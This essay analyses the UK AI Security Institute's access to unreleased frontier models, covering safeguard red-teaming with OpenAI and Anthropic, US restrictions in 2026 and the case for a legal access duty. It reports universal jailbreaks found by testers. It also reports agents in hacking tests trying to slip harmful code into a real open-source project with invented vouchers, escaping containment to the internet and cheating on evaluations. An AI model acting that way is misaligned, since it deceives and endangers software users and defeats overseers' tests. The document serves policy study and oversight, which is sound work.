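According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the institute began attacking the safeguards meant to stop people using OpenAI's products to make biological weapons in May 2025. These included the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent, released that July, and GPT-5, released in August. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal rules on biological misuse and the chain of thought of the models that monitor users. The testers could also switch off individual protections to test the others. The two teams met about once a week.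 When the testers got past a safeguard, OpenAI strengthened it and they attacked it again.

The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI says that some of them led it to change the product, correct how it enforced its rules or retrain its filters for dangerous content. One group of faults had let harmful material through without triggering the company's moderation. By the end, according to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger overall. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques, and their attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned ordinary users before they found one.

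OpenAI also pointed out that the testers, unlike criminals, knew how the safeguards worked and could not be banned. Some of the faults they found would therefore have been much harder for an attacker to discover. This makes the dozen reports a little less alarming, but it is also the reason to give testers such access, since they can find in weeks what might take attackers far longer.

The American body, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), kept testing ChatGPT Agent after its release. It found two security faults that an attacker could have combined to take over a user's session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the faults within one business day.

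Anthropic gave both governments early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which try to detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that each tested several versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before the company deployed them. The testers had models with no protection, full protection and levels in between, along with documents on how the safeguards worked and which weaknesses Anthropic already knew about. They could also see the classifiers' scores for each exchange. During the busiest periods, the teams were in touch every day.

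Anthropic describes five kinds of problem that the testers found or exploited, but does not say how many of each. It fixed some individually. One universal jailbreak worried the company more because it revealed a weakness in the whole design, so Anthropic rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards instead of patching that one fault. This is the largest change any developer has publicly credited to government testers.

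Anthropic doesn't say, however, which of the two governments' testers found the flaw. Nor does it say when it did the rebuilding, so readers can't tell whether the redesign protected Opus 4 from its first day or arrived months later. Some discoveries came only after deployment, so customers must have been using a version with weaknesses that the earlier tests had missed.

This was deep access by the standards of 2024. On Charnock and colleagues' scale, most of it still counts as black-box access to the model, combined with extensive information about the safeguards, though the classifier scores are a grey-box feature. Neither company mentions letting the institute examine a model's internals. That may not matter much for testing safeguards, since an attacker would not have access to the internals either, but it matters more for discovering whether a model has abilities that it does not show.

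Both accounts come from companies with an interest in looking responsible. The UK AI Security Institute partly supports them, having confirmed that it received in-depth access, including non-public details of the safeguards, and directed readers to both accounts. It is very unlikely that it would have done so if the companies had invented the fixes, but it gave no figures of its own.

The accounts also fill some gaps in the public record of early access. Anthropic's shows that the institute worked with Opus 4.1 before its release, and OpenAI's shows that it tested GPT-5's safeguards before launch. Counting Sonnet 4.5, which it worked on for a few days, the institute did at least some pre-release work on three more models.

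The stronger safeguards were later beaten. In February 2026 the institute announced a technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, UK AISI's list of publications. The 2025 work still made attacks harder to carry out and easier to notice, but the later jailbreaks mean that a test before one launch gives little indication of how well the safeguards will hold a year later. OpenAI itself concluded that continuing work can achieve more than a single test before release.

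### Tests of newer models in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the institute reported a "significant improvement" in the model's ability to carry out multi-step simulated cyberattacks. Later that spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. Sixteen months earlier, o1 had failed more than half of the apprentice-level challenges.

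OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has a section on the institute's hacking tests. Developers normally publish the card with the model, so the institute probably had GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has sections on the institute's tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend, and of how well people can monitor the model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 also has a section on the institute's tests. These cards are an improvement on 2024 in one respect, because customers can read about outside tests on the day they get the model. In 2024, they had to wait four weeks for the report on the upgraded Sonnet and 13 days for the one on o1.

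The developer writes the card, though, and the institute's own publications can still come later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 28 September the institute reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people then install.) It is not clear when the institute discovered this or told OpenAI. If OpenAI learned of the result after the launch, people had used the model for up to 25 days by then. If OpenAI already knew, it may have had good reasons to launch anyway, and it would be useful to know them.

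The institute's research has also shown how much a quick test can miss. In 2026 UK AISI reported that models solve harder tasks when testers allow them more computing power, so a test that allows little makes a model look less capable than it is. In July it reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that cheats can get a score that has little to do with its skill, and testers have to read the records of what it did to detect the cheating. A tester with less than a week has little time to deal with either problem.

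Testing capable models under permissive conditions has risks too. On 23 October 2026, the institute published an analysis of why Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of its tests.

### Whether a finding has ever stopped a release

In February 2024 the companies asked what would happen if the institute found a fault. Judging by the public record since then, the developer decides which faults to fix and then launches the model. The joint reports, the companies' accounts and TIME's investigation do not mention any release that a developer delayed or cancelled because of the institute's findings.

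Mythos Preview comes closest to a case in which the institute's tests affected a release. Anthropic wrote in its system card that the model's "large increase in capabilities" had led it not to make the model generally available, but to offer it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. The institute's hacking results were consistent with that assessment. But Anthropic had tested the model's abilities itself, and there is no evidence that the British results changed its mind. The decision does show that a developer will sometimes hold back a valuable product without any law requiring it, which many critics of voluntary commitments would have doubted.

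There may be other, unpublished cases. A company that postponed a launch by a week to fix a fault would have little reason to announce it, and the institute keeps much of its work confidential. At least one early test also gave no reason for a delay. Two people with knowledge of the Gemini Ultra test told TIME that it had found no significant risks beyond those already known.

Officials claim more than this evidence can support. Kanishka Narayan's remark about fixing vulnerabilities before wide use, which also appears in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, fits OpenAI's account of some faults in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, but that account does not show that vulnerabilities are usually fixed this early. The American government has also pointed to "concrete security improvements", but NIST cited the same two company accounts as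 its evidence. As far as the public can tell, both governments' claims rest largely on two blog posts, published on the same day by the companies whose products were tested.

Those posts are also a skewed sample, because developers have reason to publicise the serious faults they fixed and will probably keep quiet about any they ignored. Outsiders know that OpenAI received more than a dozen reports and acted on some of them. They don't know what happened to the rest, some of which may have been minor, or how many reports other developers received.

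The tests should be judged by the faults they helped fix as well as the launches they stopped. If testers find a fault in May and engineers fix it in June, a launch in July can go ahead safely, which is better than a delay. The 2025 work on safeguards was useful mainly because it began early enough for such fixes. This also suited the companies, since they could repair a filter without giving up a launch date.

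The hardest case for voluntary testing would be a serious danger that testers find in the last week before launch and engineers can't fix in time. The developer would then have to choose between keeping its launch date and following the advice of a body that cannot overrule it. No such case is publicly known, but when testing lasts less than a week, as it did for Sonnet 4.5, almost any serious finding would come that late.

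## The White House request to withhold models in 2026

For most of the three years after the June pledge, British testers needed only a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model. In 2026 the US government began deciding who could use the most capable American models, so its consent mattered too. Nobody had said in 2023 whether a company's promise to Britain would still hold if the company's own government objected.

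The US government first wanted to test the models itself. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to government testing. On 2 June an executive order asked developers to submit new models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. After lobbying, the period was reportedly shortened from 90 days, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a comment from the London foreign policy think tank Chatham House.

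### The June export restrictions

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also had Mythos 5, a version with weaker safeguards for vetted users. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) explains. Anthropic couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

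The government said it was concerned about a reported jailbreak. According to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, the technique involved asking the model to read a program's code and identify its flaws. Anthropic objected that rival models could do the same and that security teams did it routinely. It warned that applying such a standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions.

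Keir Starmer, then prime minister, spent the weekend lobbying for a British exemption. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that American officials had indicated that any relaxation of the ban would more likely apply to every country. On 26 June they let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions altogether. Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day.

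The reports mention no exception for allied governments' testers, so the institute presumably lost any access it had to the two models for at least two weeks. Anthropic can hardly be blamed for that, because it was under a legal order. However, export specialists doubted that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it.

In late June 2026, the White House's science office and its Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates computer security policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

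In July CNBC reported that the administration was also deciding which organisations could join the two companies' early-access programmes. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an official as saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing models' cybersecurity risks by 4 August, when it met AI companies.

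### The release of Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. They are the same model with different safeguards, as eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains. Mythos 5.1 permits sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to "a broader set of domestic and international partners as quickly as possible".

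About a week later the Financial Times reported that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1 before release, although comparable American organisations had. British officials feared that American developers were turning protectionist. The Cabinet Office ordered a rapid review, and some in government suspected that the Trump administration was behind the decision, according to ExchangeWire's *Digest*.

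The Cabinet Office avoided criticising Anthropic in public. Its spokesperson said that the risks of AI cross borders and "no country can tackle them alone", and pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. The Jones article had not specified the timing of those tests. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, later acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model, so the account of the withholding no longer rests on unnamed sources.

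Several reports, including *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), called this the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Given Politico's report about Claude 3, it is safer to say that Mythos 5.1 is the first model Anthropic is known to have withheld since it began sharing unreleased models with the institute in 2024.

The institute could use Fable 5.1 like any other customer once it was on sale, but Fable's safeguards block much of the work that testers need a model to attempt. A criminal who broke those safeguards might get abilities that British officials had been unable to measure, so from 1 September Britain was exposed to an underlying model it had not tested in its less restricted form.

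### The August incident as a possible reason

Anthropic has not explained why it withheld the model. Besides pressure from Washington, one other plausible reason is that AI agents took unauthorised actions during the institute's hacking tests, as the institute disclosed in August. Ticong (2026) gives the details in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute counted 19 such actions in 10 of its 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. One agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it to the person who approved changes. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test.

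Anthropic said that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had both contributed, and it paused some outside cyber evaluations. It might reasonably have hesitated to send its next model after one had just attacked a real project during a British test. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, though the company cautioned that such results don't predict behaviour in real use.

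The incident probably doesn't explain the whole decision. Anthropic also had containment problems, and in September it published a review of four cases in which Claude models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests. A pause on cyber evaluations would not obviously rule out tests in biology. Anthropic mentioned coordination with the US government when it explained who could use Mythos 5.1, but it did not suggest that foreign partners first had to improve their security.

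The European Union's experience also suggests that Washington influenced access to the models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no part in the British incident. The Next Web reported that ENISA started testing the older Mythos 5 in the second week of September, after months of talks, but still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

### The request that Politico reported

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to a Reuters account in Deccan Chronicle. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

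The evidence for this request is much better than what Politico had in 2024, because the senior official defended the request instead of denying it. The official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before the models went to partners. Asked to justify the policy, the official said "Because they're American companies" and called it "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

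The security argument has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps whoever uses it first, and each additional organisation with access is another place a dangerous version could leak from. The United States would also have to deal with the consequences if an American model were used against American systems.

The argument is much weaker for a trusted ally's testers, who look for faults that the developer can then repair, because Americans benefit from the repairs too. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. Chatham House had argued in July that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence available to everyone in a crisis.

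Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thought the dispute was about more than security. According to The Next Web, he said Washington sees its lead in AI as a strategic asset, so a British-led network of safety institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British AI strategy that relied on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "unserious". If he is right, Britain won't be able to preserve its access just by showing that its tests are careful and useful.

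### Whether the policy covered every frontier model

The official's word "every" is hard to square with what happened to other models released that summer.

| Model | American limits on release | What is known about British testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | At first, only partners the government had approved | OpenAI's system card reports the institute's tests |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No foreign access from 12 June, then selected US organisations | The institute had tested it by August |
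| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Selected US organisations | Not tested before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | None known | Tested before public release, according to the Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None known | Withheld, according to Kelly |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | None known | Unclear |

The institute tested at least three of these models despite the supposed policy. Those tests contradict the official's account only if the policy barred the British from testing altogether. If the policy was to let Americans test first, the institute could have received each model after the Americans did. The White House may also have begun applying an existing policy to foreign governments only after the institute had received Astra. The dates of the American tests would help settle this, but neither government has published them.

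The three models at the bottom of the table appeared on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. Kelly linked the request to these models and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. Stan's account of Politico's report names only Mythos 5.1 as withheld, so the claim about Opus 5.5 needs better evidence.

The request also may not have caused the withholding of Mythos 5.1, since no report gives the date of the request. Politico treated Anthropic's conduct as apparent compliance, which implies that the company knew what the White House wanted before 1 September. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House acted in September and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. That order of events is possible only if the request and the release came on the same day. More likely,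 the White House had told Anthropic what it wanted in August, or Anthropic had anticipated this after its experience in June.

### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan. According to a Reuters summary published in the Straits Times, developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Narayan's assurance that the institute would keep its access supports the story, but it is one government's account of another government's decision.

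In his account of the Telegraph story, Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, while Reuters used "requested". Reuters' wording is more likely to be accurate, because it matches Politico's original report and no published order has come to light. Butcher also lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose models Britain could test again, which implies that the institute had lost access to DeepMind's models. However, the accounts of the September request mention only OpenAI and Anthropic.

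Lobbying failed in June but may have worked in October because Britain was then asking for less. Starmer had wanted a whole country exempted from a legal order, while Narayan needed only an informal request withdrawn for one government body. But Narayan's lobbying may not have been decisive. The administration's position on AI seemed to be shifting anyway, and on 9 October its new task force said developers must report security incidents with their models. The American review may also have finished, leaving little reason to keep the request.

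The interruption lasted longer for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 than the 17 days sometimes given, which is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The model had been out for 40 days by 11 October, and the institute should have had it before the release. The delay was longer still if Anthropic did not hand over the model as soon as the White House relented.

### Access since the reversal

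There is no public sign that it did. By 25 November, AISI had posted nothing about Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna. Its latest articles on individual American models were about GPT-6 Astra and the incident with Mythos 5. It had tested both models earlier.

This is weak evidence that the institute still lacks the models, because it doesn't write an article about everything it tests. The same list has no article named after GPT-5.6, although OpenAI's system card reports the institute's work on that model. Testers might also have received Mythos 5.1 in October and still be writing up their findings. Washington has reportedly removed its objection, but neither Anthropic nor the institute has announced a handover, so it is unclear whether the institute has the models.

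Mythos 5 gives some idea of how long wider access can take. At the start of July, Anthropic was already coordinating with the US government to extend that model to international partners, much as it later promised to do for Mythos 5.1. ENISA began its tests about ten weeks later. A similar delay for Mythos 5.1 would have ended in mid-November.

### A broken pledge or an obedient company

Anthropic broke none of its published promises to Britain, since neither the June pledge nor its 2025 memorandum guaranteed access to each model before release. But Britain's access to Mythos 5.1 is hard to call "priority access", because a group of American organisations that had no part in the arrangement with Sunak came ahead of the British government.

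Anthropic had strong enough reasons to comply with the White House's request that officials hardly needed to threaten it. The Commerce Department had taken the company's two best models off the market in June, and earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk", a dispute still in the courts that summer. The White House's position in July was that companies made their own decisions about releases. Taken literally, this means Anthropic decided to put Washington first, though how far that was its choice depends on how free it was to refuse.

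Anthropic still had some room to help the British, because the request, as Politico described it, was to wait for an American review, and Anthropic controlled its launch date. Suppose a developer has its final model 30 days before launch and the American tests take ten days (an invented figure). That leaves the institute 20 days, enough for its standard tests. If the Americans take all 30, the developer can still give the institute time to test by launching later. Anthropic could perhaps have done this for Mythos 5.1, at some commercial cost, provided US officials cleared the model for foreign testers once their review was over. Anthropic's announcement suggests that they had not cleared it by 1 September.

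It could also have been more open. In June it publicly disputed the government's reasoning, but in September it did not tell British officials whether the obstacle was Washington, the August incident or a change in its own policy. An explanation would have been a much smaller sacrifice than a delayed launch, though it might have angered the White House.

The American government had also joined the Bletchley testing agreement, which supports its claim to test American models but also calls for governments to cooperate. A government can test a model first without keeping an ally out until it finishes, as the two countries' AI safety institutes showed in 2024 when they tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together. There are no reports that Washington offered Britain a joint test of Mythos 5.1 or the results of its own tests.

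Anthropic was mainly obeying the US government, and in doing so it fell short of the purpose of the 2023 pledge but did not breach its wording. OpenAI's conduct is harder to judge because nobody has shown that it withheld a particular model in response to the request.

The White House's reasoning would be harder to apply to Google DeepMind. DeepMind belongs to an American company, but it is based in London and promised the institute priority access to its frontier models in a December 2025 memorandum. If Washington asked DeepMind to withhold a model built largely in Britain, both governments could cite Bletchley to claim the right to ensure the model was tested.

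## Whether a legal duty to give access would settle the dispute

In September 2026 an informal request from the White House was enough to interrupt British testing. No British law required developers to hand over their models, so a company that held one back risked little more than criticism. Conservative and Labour governments had both considered such a law since 2023, and Labour had promised one, but neither party had introduced a bill.

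### Three years of promised legislation

Sunak's government wanted to study frontier models before regulating them. In its founding paper for the institute, it called a better understanding of the risks "the first step", which would "then inform our regulatory framework". This order was reasonable in 2023, when nobody knew which tests a law should require, but it left officials relying on the companies' goodwill for access to the models.

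According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, a House of Lords committee wanted ministers to go further and called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models in its report on large language models, even though it thought warnings about threats to human existence were exaggerated.

Labour also went further. Peter Kyle said the party would work to make the companies' commitments mandatory, according to a brief from the campaign group ControlAI. Labour won the election in July 2024. In its January 2025 reply to the Commons science committee, the new government promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and to put the institute on a statutory footing. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the statutory footing was meant to strengthen the institute's "voluntary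 collaboration role".

An act of Parliament could make the institute permanent and more independent without requiring developers to give it access to their models. ControlAI presented the statutory footing as a step towards its own proposal to turn the institute into a regulator, but ministers had not promised to make it one.

The consultation was repeatedly delayed. In autumn 2025 a witness told the UK Parliament's human rights committee that it had moved into the new year, "if rumours are to be believed", and that the government described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". A peer asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. On 28 October 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, as Parallel Parliament records. Oversight at that stage may suit a hospital's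 diagnostic software, but it does not provide access to a model that nobody is using yet. In May 2026 an MP called the reliance on voluntary commitments insufficient, and a minister gave much the same answer as Lloyd had, according to the website Westminster Brief.

Ministers became less definite about legislation that summer, as AI agents crossed boundaries during security tests. Kanishka Narayan told Reuters that if regulation seemed likely to help, "of course, we will look at it", though he didn't want to end up "obsessing only with the mechanism" (ITPro, *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*). On 6 August 2026, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that he still defended the voluntary system but would not rule out a law.

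### The arguments of autumn 2026

On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement", according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). But the committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, in cases such as deepfaked sexual images and the profiling of prisoners. A bill could deal with all of these without giving the institute a right to see unreleased models.

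A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, dealt with access directly in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. It listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, the second of which was the lack of statutory powers for model access. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". It also acknowledged that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction.

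The institute was not asking for such powers, and said in October that it did not seek to mandate requirements. That same month, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. The institute's statement is weak evidence of what its staff privately want, because a government body can hardly campaign for a law that ministers have put off. In 2024, when the planned legislation was government policy, the institute's leaders had called it a critical step towards the power and independence they needed.

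On 29 November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, about AI companies using AI to build their next models. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) warned that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, though the directors remained "highly uncertain". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed the methods would work on more powerful systems. The letter can be used to argue for or against compulsion. Lacking access to a model matters more if capabilities are advancing this fast, but a power to approve models is less useful if nobody can tell which ones are safe.

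The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. The third of the four principles he set out was that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should be able to check how developers manage risks, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). But when MPs asked about an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027, that safeguards might have to start sooner, and that the government has no timetable for a bill. For now, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he is offering developers the institute's help with independent evaluation,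 which they can decline.

The disagreement reached the top of government within a week. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. She wanted this evaluation to become an established requirement, like safety assessment for aircraft and medicines. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on independent testing, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The two positions are compatible in principle, since a requirement could come from an international agreement, but British ministers had no means of enforcing what Metreweli wanted.

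### The case for a duty

In May 2024, a month after Politico's story, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that the AI Safety Institute and other regulators should have the power to demand models, their training data and the accompanying documents. Britain could make access a condition of operating in the country, a market of nearly 70 million people, though the think tank also wanted British rules to align with American and European ones.

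Its first argument was that companies can withdraw their goodwill. In 2024 the evidence for this was an anonymously sourced story. The evidence is now much better, because a developer that had shared several models in advance withheld Mythos 5.1, and Britain had no legal remedy.

The think tank also argued that evaluations are "meaningless" unless testers have the power to block a dangerous release. It compared the voluntary system to one in which drug companies set the standards for testing their own medicines and regulators cannot refuse approval. "Meaningless" goes too far, since OpenAI and Anthropic fixed faults in 2025 that government testers could not have forced them to fix. The argument is much stronger for the case the MPs raised in November, in which the testers think a model is dangerous and the company disagrees. No such case is publicly known, but a law is most useful if it is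 in place before one occurs.

But the think tank also argued that laboratory tests of a model reveal little about whether a product built on it is safe, because safety depends on how people use it. If so, a decision to block a release based on those tests would rest on weak evidence, which makes the demand for access easier to defend than the demand for a veto. The think tank proposed that the institute work with sector regulators to test products in context. This makes sense for a medical chatbot, but it doesn't help much with a model that could teach someone to make a pathogen, because the danger there comes from the information the model can provide.

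The Ada Lovelace Institute returned to the subject in August 2025 with five tests for the expected bill. MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) mentions three of them: who decides what "safe AI" means, how the government could know that a system is safe to deploy, and what powers regulators would have to intervene. Developers had asked the government similar questions in early 2024, which suggests that both critics and companies had reason to want the terms in writing.

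Cost is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. The think tank estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and warned that regulating AI could cost more. Metreweli put the AI Security Institute's annual funding at £80 million. The think tank suggested that fees or levies on industry could cover the extra cost.

### The case against a duty

Under a legal duty, the AI Security Institute might lose its cooperative relations with developers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* advises against making the AI Security Institute a regulator because this would threaten its status as a trusted partner. The security institute could lose the openness that made the safeguard testing of 2025 useful, since a law that forces a company to hand over a model and specified documents can't easily force an engineer to mention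 a weakness that nobody asked about.

Parliament could reduce this problem by giving a separate regulator, perhaps the one Sobel's committee wants, the power to demand a model. The institute would carry out the tests and have no power to punish anyone. Developers would still be somewhat more guarded than they are now, because they would expect bad results to reach the regulator.

Reynolds objected that companies might keep their products out of Britain. He argued that a law designed to slow AI development could leave the country without the technology it needs to defend itself. Business Quarter adds that British organisations mostly buy advanced AI as subscriptions and cloud services, so a rule setting conditions for launching in Britain could affect many industries at once.

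The risk that companies will avoid the UK depends on how demanding the law is. A duty to provide access for a few weeks would not slow development, and would mostly require companies to do what several already do voluntarily. A power to veto releases would give them much more reason to stay away. But if a developer launched elsewhere first, even a short delay in the UK could allow criminals abroad to use the new model against British targets before British defenders could buy it.

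Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. In November 2026 they proposed that it help build up Britain's private testing industry, for instance by developing its Inspect software into a common standard and helping to set requirements that the national accreditation body could certify firms against. They also wanted it to do more research on problems such as identifying and tracing AI agents. The institute could do this work without any developer's permission, so a developer's refusal to give access would do less damage.

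Concentrating on standards and research is good advice for an institute that could lose its main activity at another government's request, but it isn't a substitute for access. Even a private firm that the accreditation body has certified needs someone to give it the model. The institute might cope better with the next refusal, but the public would know no more about the model.

### What a statute would have to define

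Parliament would first have to decide which models the duty covers. If a statute let companies decide what counts as "experimental" or a frontier model, the arguments over Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 would continue. An act would need a threshold based on capability or computing power, but any number written into the act itself would soon be out of date. The Tony Blair Institute suggests leaving thresholds and model access to delegated rules, which ministers can change without a new act.

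A legal duty would also have to define release. The obvious definition, launching a product in Britain, would miss the most important case, Mythos 5.1, which was not launched there. But Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, was on sale in Britain. The duty should therefore attach to the underlying model, so that a developer selling any version of it in Britain has to provide the less restricted versions for testing.

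The statute would need to set a notice period. The institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2024 the companies, by contrast, complained that nobody would tell them how long the tests would take. A fair law would bind both sides. For example, it might require a developer to provide the model 20 business days before launch, but allow the launch to go ahead on time even if the testers had not finished.

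Deciding which version testers should get is harder. The testers of o1 had to work with a faulty early version. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2024 of a "bait-and-switch", in which a company submits one version and sells another. A statute could require companies to provide two versions, one without refusal training and one with the safeguards customers will get. If a company then changed the model substantially, the 20 days would start again. But that rule would penalise companies for fixing faults the testers had found, so repairs to safeguards would need an exemption.

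Then the law would have to say what follows from a finding, which the companies asked about in February 2024 and the institute couldn't tell them. Three answers are possible, in rising order of severity:

- the developer must reply in writing before launch, with a fix or a reason for not making one;
- the developer must fix any fault above a threshold before it may launch;
- a regulator may forbid the launch.

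The first is practical now. The others need an agreed definition of a serious fault, which the institute was still working on when it described its early lessons. They also carry a greater risk of error, because a regulator could delay a useful model over a danger that turns out to be minor.

The final question is what the penalty for refusing access would be. In 2024 MPs wanted ministers to name developers that refused, and a statute could require that at almost no cost. Fines would work best against a company with staff and property in Britain, so Google DeepMind, which has promised the institute the most in writing, would be among the most exposed. A ban on sales would be the heaviest penalty, but companies might doubt that ministers would use it after Starmer lobbied in June 2026 to get Anthropic's models back.

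### Which disputes a British law could settle

| Dispute | Could a British law settle it? |
|---|---|
| What the companies promised in 2023 | No, though the answer would matter much less once the law set out their duties |
| Whether an "experimental" or limited release counts | Yes, by defining release and attaching the duty to the underlying model |
| How long testers get, and with which version | Mostly, although testers would still depend on the company's help to use the time well |
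| What a developer must do about a serious finding | Partly: it could require a reply at once, but a veto needs better tests |
| Which models the institute received, and who refused | Yes, and ministers could publish most of this without a law |
| Whether the US government can hold back an American model | No |

A statute would still have some effect in the American dispute. The White House made a request in September, so Anthropic was legally free to refuse it. With a British statute in force, the company could have replied that it had to provide the model. But the White House could then have turned its request into an order, as the Commerce Department had done in June. An American company facing an American order and a British duty would almost certainly obey its own government. It could then avoid breaking British law only by keeping the model off the British market, which would leave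 Britain unable to test the model or use it.

The European Union's experience also suggests that legislation has limited power here. It has binding rules for advanced AI and a much larger market than Britain, yet in September its cybersecurity agency was still waiting for Mythos 5.1. (The comparison is imperfect, because that agency does not enforce the rules.)

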